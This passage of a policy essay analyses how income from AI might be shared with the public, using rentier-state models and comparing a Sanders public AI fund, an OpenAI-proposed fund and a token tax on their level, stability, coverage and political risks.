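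The most hopeful reply is that AI may make people so cheap to support that a ruler would gain almost nothing by refusing. In the example with AI police, the ruler would spend up to 2.1% of revenue on welfare out of self-interest alone. Welfare that costs 20 out of revenue of 100 is far above that limit. But if AI tripled revenue to 300 and cut the cost of the same welfare to 6, that welfare would take only 2% of revenue. The ruler would then get 0.95 × 294 = 279.3 by sharing, slightly more than the 279 from keeping everything.

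Even if self-interest didn't lead a ruler to share revenue, a little goodwill would be enough. With revenue of 100 and welfare that costs 3, sharing yields the ruler 92.15 and keeping everything yields 93. A ruler who cared even slightly about the public would give up the 0.85 difference. Qatar, where rents per citizen are enormous, suggests that people can live very well under a ruler who has little to fear from them.

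But not everything people need will become cheap. Song assumes that land, good locations, energy connections and human attention stay scarce when automated goods cost almost nothing. In the model, a group's share of the scarce goods is a weighted average of its share of purchasing power and its share of the scarce assets. With equal weights, a group with 10% of the purchasing power and none of the land gets 5% of the scarce goods. Its members could have unlimited software and medical advice and still be unable to afford a home in a city.

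Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Supporting the public would then cost the ruler more, because the electricity that heats homes could run a data centre instead.

Low cost also does little to make benefits unconditional. Saddam Hussein's ration was cheap and reached nearly everyone, but he still used it to punish deserters and opponents. A ruler with AI surveillance could find disloyal people more easily than Saddam's neighbourhood officials did and stop their payments at once. Cheap provision would therefore raise people's benefits much more than it would make them secure.

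### Three proposals for sharing AI income

In June 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a public fund that would own a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies. The fund would get this stake through a one-time 50% tax, according to MoveOn's *Tell Congress*, a petition in favour of the bill. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, puts the fund's value at about $7 trillion and its first yearly payment at 5% of that, or $1,000 for everyone in the country. An independent commission would manage the fund and could block decisions that harmed the public.

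OpenAI had proposed a milder version in April, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). AI companies would provide some of the initial money for a nationally managed fund, according to The Next Web (2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to American citizens.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the units of text that language models process and AI companies charge for. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would pay the government 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it sold. Each government would collect the tax on AI used in its own country, so countries without AI companies would receive money too. Data centre operators would check the number of tokens, because AI companies could otherwise misreport it.

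| Test | Sanders's fund | OpenAI's fund | Token tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | About $1,000 a year each | Depends on contributions and returns | At 10%, would need $3.5 trillion of taxable sales to match Sanders's fund |
| Stability | Depends on a few AI companies | Depends on a wider range of businesses | Depends on spending on AI |
| Coverage | Everyone in the US | US citizens | Depends on how governments spend it |
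| Conditions | None needed for an equal payment | None needed for an equal payment | Depends on how governments spend it |
| Redress | Courts, until Congress changes the law | Courts, until Congress changes the law | No personal claim to the money |

Sanders's fund would be large in total but would hold only about $20,000 for each US resident, compared with $645,000 per citizen in Kuwait's funds and $1.4 million in Qatar's. To pay every resident $20,000 a year at the same 5% rate, it would have to be about 20 times as large. MoveOn says the returns could also support programmes such as health care, but paying each resident $1,000 a year would use up the whole 5%.

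A small payment might even cause conflict. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that giving people a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but a small share can trigger it. It also finds that paying people directly prevents conflict better than paying local governments, which favours dividends if they are large enough.

Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as models, but they moved their oil money into other investments, while his fund would keep its money in AI companies. One advantage is that dividends could grow if AI increased profits while reducing wages. But if the companies paid out less than 5% of their value in a year, the fund would have to sell shares. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the industries behind the existing funds. For example, oil stays in the ground when an oilfield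 changes owners, but an AI company's best engineers can leave and start a competitor. OpenAI's fund would spread its money more widely, which should make its payments steadier.

Public ownership also creates political risks. If a president gained control of Sanders's commission, the government would hold half of the AI industry and need taxpayers less. Chávez's control of Venezuela's oil company had a similar effect. People who receive dividends may also oppose safety rules that would reduce AI profits. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies support a public fund partly as insurance against regulation.

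Paying only citizens, as OpenAI proposes, would exclude foreign residents who lost their jobs to AI and give the government a financial reason to restrict citizenship. American courts protect citizenship much better than Kuwait's do, but countries without such courts might copy the fund.

The token tax applies only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging businesses from investing in AI. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay no token tax on the AI's work, and the tax would miss much of the change it is meant to compensate for.

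*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a surcharge on large firms' profits above what they earned before they adopted AI. The government would pass the money to workers in the most affected jobs and places. If it measured the effect on people by how much their earnings had fallen, a graduate who never found a first job could receive little, much like the young Gulf citizens whom the state no longer hires.

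Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax early, before they lose their reasons to do so. But a later government could repeal or ignore a law that voters won while they were still powerful, as Alaska's politicians have ignored the dividend formula since 2016. Americans could protect a fund better by writing it into the US Constitution, as Alaskans did with their fund's principal in their state constitution. That would be much harder than passing an ordinary law, because an amendment normally needs the support of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.
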